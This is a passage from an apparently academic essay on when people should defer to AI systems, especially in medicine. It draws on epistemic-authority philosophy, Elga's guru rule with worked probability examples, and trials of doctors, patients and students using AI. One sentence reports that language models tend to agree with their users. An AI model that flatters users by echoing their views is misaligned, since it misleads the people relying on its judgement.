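Lange thinks few current systems warrant default deference, though some narrow medical imaging programs come close. The woman with the family letters would not defer to her chatbot by default, on the first ground, because nobody has validated it on village stations.

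Lange presents this as a total evidence view, in which the system's output adds to the user's reasons without replacing them. But under his rule, the user should defer when none of the four grounds holds. If the doctor had a faint impression that the lungs looked clear, it wouldn't lower her confidence in the program's verdict, and she would believe what a preemptionist would tell her to believe.

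The exceptions don't distinguish the two views either. In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited form of preemption. They argue that learning an authority's belief gives a layperson reason to think that someone better at evaluating her evidence has already done so, and that she should then stop relying on that evidence directly. This reason disappears if the authority never had the evidence, and Lange makes an exception for the same case.

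Lange's rule is closer to preemption with exceptions than to weighing. It takes more work to follow than preemption without exceptions, because the doctor can't know whether she has relevant evidence that the program lacked unless she has examined the patient and thought about what she found.

### Authority or tool?

Lange assumes that an AI system can be an authority. Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026) deny this for medicine in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*. They argue that doctors' authority comes from the scientific method behind medical practice, which involves looking for causes and testing them empirically. Medical AI finds statistically accurate correlations, which they regard as a different method. Until there is a way to accommodate this difference within medicine, they think AI should be subject to the authority of medical practice and serve as one of doctors' many useful tools.

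The argument is stronger for treatment than for diagnosis. A doctor diagnosing pneumonia can use any reliable sign of it, whatever connects the sign to the disease, but a doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what the treatment will cause. For example, the rule that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die was accurate but dangerous as a guide to care.

Calling the program a tool also does not settle how much weight its output deserves. If a patient's forehead feels cool but a good thermometer reads 39.5°C, the doctor should believe the thermometer. Zagzebski's own theory allows for this, since an authority in her sense can be an object as well as a person, according to the review of *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

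### When the system lacks your evidence

Lange's rule specifies when the doctor should stop deferring, but not what she should believe after that. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, offers an answer for the case where the source lacks some of her evidence.

Elga calls a source an expert if it has all the evidence you have and you trust its judgement completely, so that you can follow the Reflection principle and adopt its probability. His weather forecaster is normally an expert for him. But suppose he has been secretly seeding the clouds to make it rain, and the forecaster, who doesn't know, gives rain 5%. He should then adopt the probability she would have if she knew about the seeding. He calls a source that he treats in this way a guru. You trust a guru's judgement as much as an expert's, but the guru may lack some of your evidence. If P is your probability function, P′ the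 source's, H the claim and X your extra evidence, the rule for a guru is:

P(H | the source has P′) = P′(H | X)

Suppose the X-ray program gives a 90% probability of pneumonia, and its percentages are calibrated for patients like this one. The doctor has also examined the patient and seen a blood test, and that evidence alone would support a probability of 30%. The probability she should assign depends on whether the program already used her evidence.

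If the program saw only the X-ray, the doctor has to combine its figure with her own. Assume that half of such patients have pneumonia and that, once we know whether a patient has it, the X-ray gives no further information about the doctor's evidence. The program's 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the doctor's 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Because the starting odds were even, she can multiply these to get 27 to 7, or about 79%. Averaging the two percentages to get 60% would be a mistake because it would ignore how much stronger the program's evidence is.

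If the program had already used her examination and the blood test, she should keep its 90% estimate, because lowering it to 79% would count her evidence twice. The preemptionists are therefore right about this case, and Dormandy is right about cases where the user has evidence the program hasn't used.

When the starting odds aren't even, the doctor also has to divide by them, because both figures already include them. This can change whether her evidence counts for or against the diagnosis.

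| Share of such patients who have pneumonia | Program's figure | Doctor's separate figure | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 30% | 79% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 95% |
| 10% | 90% | 30% | 97% |

In the last row, only one patient in ten has pneumonia, so evidence that leads a doctor to estimate 30% makes pneumonia more likely than it was before. Her estimate therefore supports the program's conclusion rather than giving her a reason to doubt it.

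A forecaster may be unavailable, but a chatbot can take new evidence at any time, and Lange suggests prompting it for an updated assessment. The doctor would do best to enter the blood result without her opinion of it, since language models tend to agree with their users.

Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, even to a guru. If his forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. And nobody should be certain of their ability to pick good advisors.

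### People and AI deciding together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23.

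When the AI was better than the people, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. When the people were better, it beat them by 0.46. One group of researchers found both patterns with the same experimental design and equally accurate programs:

| Task | Program alone | People alone | People with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
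| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Raz would predict the hotel result, since people would have scored four points higher if they had always followed the program. The bird result supports weighing the program's advice against one's own judgement, because people who used both did far better than people or the program alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the program. The systems in these experiments are now old, and as AI improves, more tasks will probably resemble the hotel reviews.

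Members of the public did badly with chatbots in a more recent experiment. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual sources, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

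When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right action 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5 percent of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2 percent of the time. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming conditions.

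People often left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message described only part of the problem. People also failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were right, compared with 38.7 percent of the conditions in people's final answers. These models are old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a guru can't take account of evidence that nobody provides, and a person who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones gains little by weighing them.

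Results with clinicians are mixed. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, reports that doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that chance could explain. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. In another trial, 92 doctors made decisions about patients' care in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case.

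Missing information doesn't seem to explain the doctors' small gains. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined chat logs from two randomised trials and found that doctors who pasted in the whole case scored no higher than those who typed short queries.

Newer trials show that the benefit of using a language model depends heavily on the user and the setting. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a 2026 trial with 68 students, those who used a model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those who didn't. The students knew little about these diseases, so even mostly copying the model's answer would have helped them a lot. In a 2026 radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, the format of the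 advice made a large difference, and neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses significantly improved doctors' accuracy.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the largest of these trials, which involved 9,691 real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya in 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients there but are not doctors, to work with or without a language model. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinical officers had the model and 2.0 percent of the others. After statistical adjustment, the estimate favoured the model but was still compatible with no effect. The model appeared safe, and any benefit was probably modest.

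### Knowing when to overrule

People who know less than the system usually can't tell when to overrule it, and they may find it hard to learn. Elga imagines two friends who think they are equally good at judging horse races but disagree about which horse won. He thinks it would be absurd for either to conclude from the disagreement alone that the other is the worse judge. A doctor who counts every disagreement with the system as the system's mistake makes the same error, and she will grow more confident in overruling it without having learned anything about it. To learn when to overrule it, she needs to find out what was actually wrong with the patient.

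Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. When people got an explanation of the AI's advice but never learned the right answer, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both the explanation and the right answer, the combination did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty around that figure includes zero.

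No study in the set varied only the feedback, so something else about the studies might explain the difference. But explanations plausibly help only if people can learn which ones go with right answers. Delayed or unclear feedback would help less, and a doctor may wait months to learn whether she was right to overrule a program, or never find out.

Another approach is to decide in advance who does what, so that nobody has to judge case by case whether to trust the system. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, for example, the program's score determined whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. The average result was positive, but there were too few experiments to rule out chance.

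### Losing the skill to check

Relying on a system may also leave people less able to check it later. Lackey similarly argues that someone who sets aside everything except a human authority's word has no reason to collect other evidence, so they have little left to go on if they stop trusting the authority. Marchal and colleagues list "cognitive deskilling" among the risks of relying on AI for knowledge.

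The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres where experienced doctors had begun using a program that highlights possible growths on the screen during the examination. In colonoscopies they did without its help, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before the centres introduced the program and 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, and a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

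Other studies concern people who are still learning. In a 2025 paper, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Compared with students who had no chatbot, those who practised maths with an ordinary one did 48 percent better on the practice problems but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints largely avoided the harm. In 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported a trial in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, and the others scored 67 percent. Both experiments measured learning over short periods, so they don't show that established skills fade, but people who never learn a skill can't use it to check an AI system's answers.

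Lange thinks his rule reduces the danger, because experts who have to watch for exceptions must stay engaged. The Polish result suggests this may not be enough. The doctors there still examined every patient and made every decision, yet their unaided performance seems to have declined.

How much the loss of a skill matters depends on what else could reveal an error. Cooks have lost little by no longer judging weight by hand, since anyone can test a scale with a known weight. A hospital can also find out without skilled readers that a screening program has got worse, by counting the cancers that appear later. But the count comes too late for the patients whose cancers the program missed. To catch a wrong reading while there is still time to act, the hospital needs people who can read the images themselves.

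The doctor could keep in practice by writing down her own diagnosis before she sees the program's. This would take time, but it wouldn't make her less accurate, because she could still adopt the program's verdict afterwards. Even a strict preemptionist could do it, since preemption concerns only what she should believe in the end. Once the patients' outcomes were known, she could also use her notes to see whether she or the program had been right when they disagreed.
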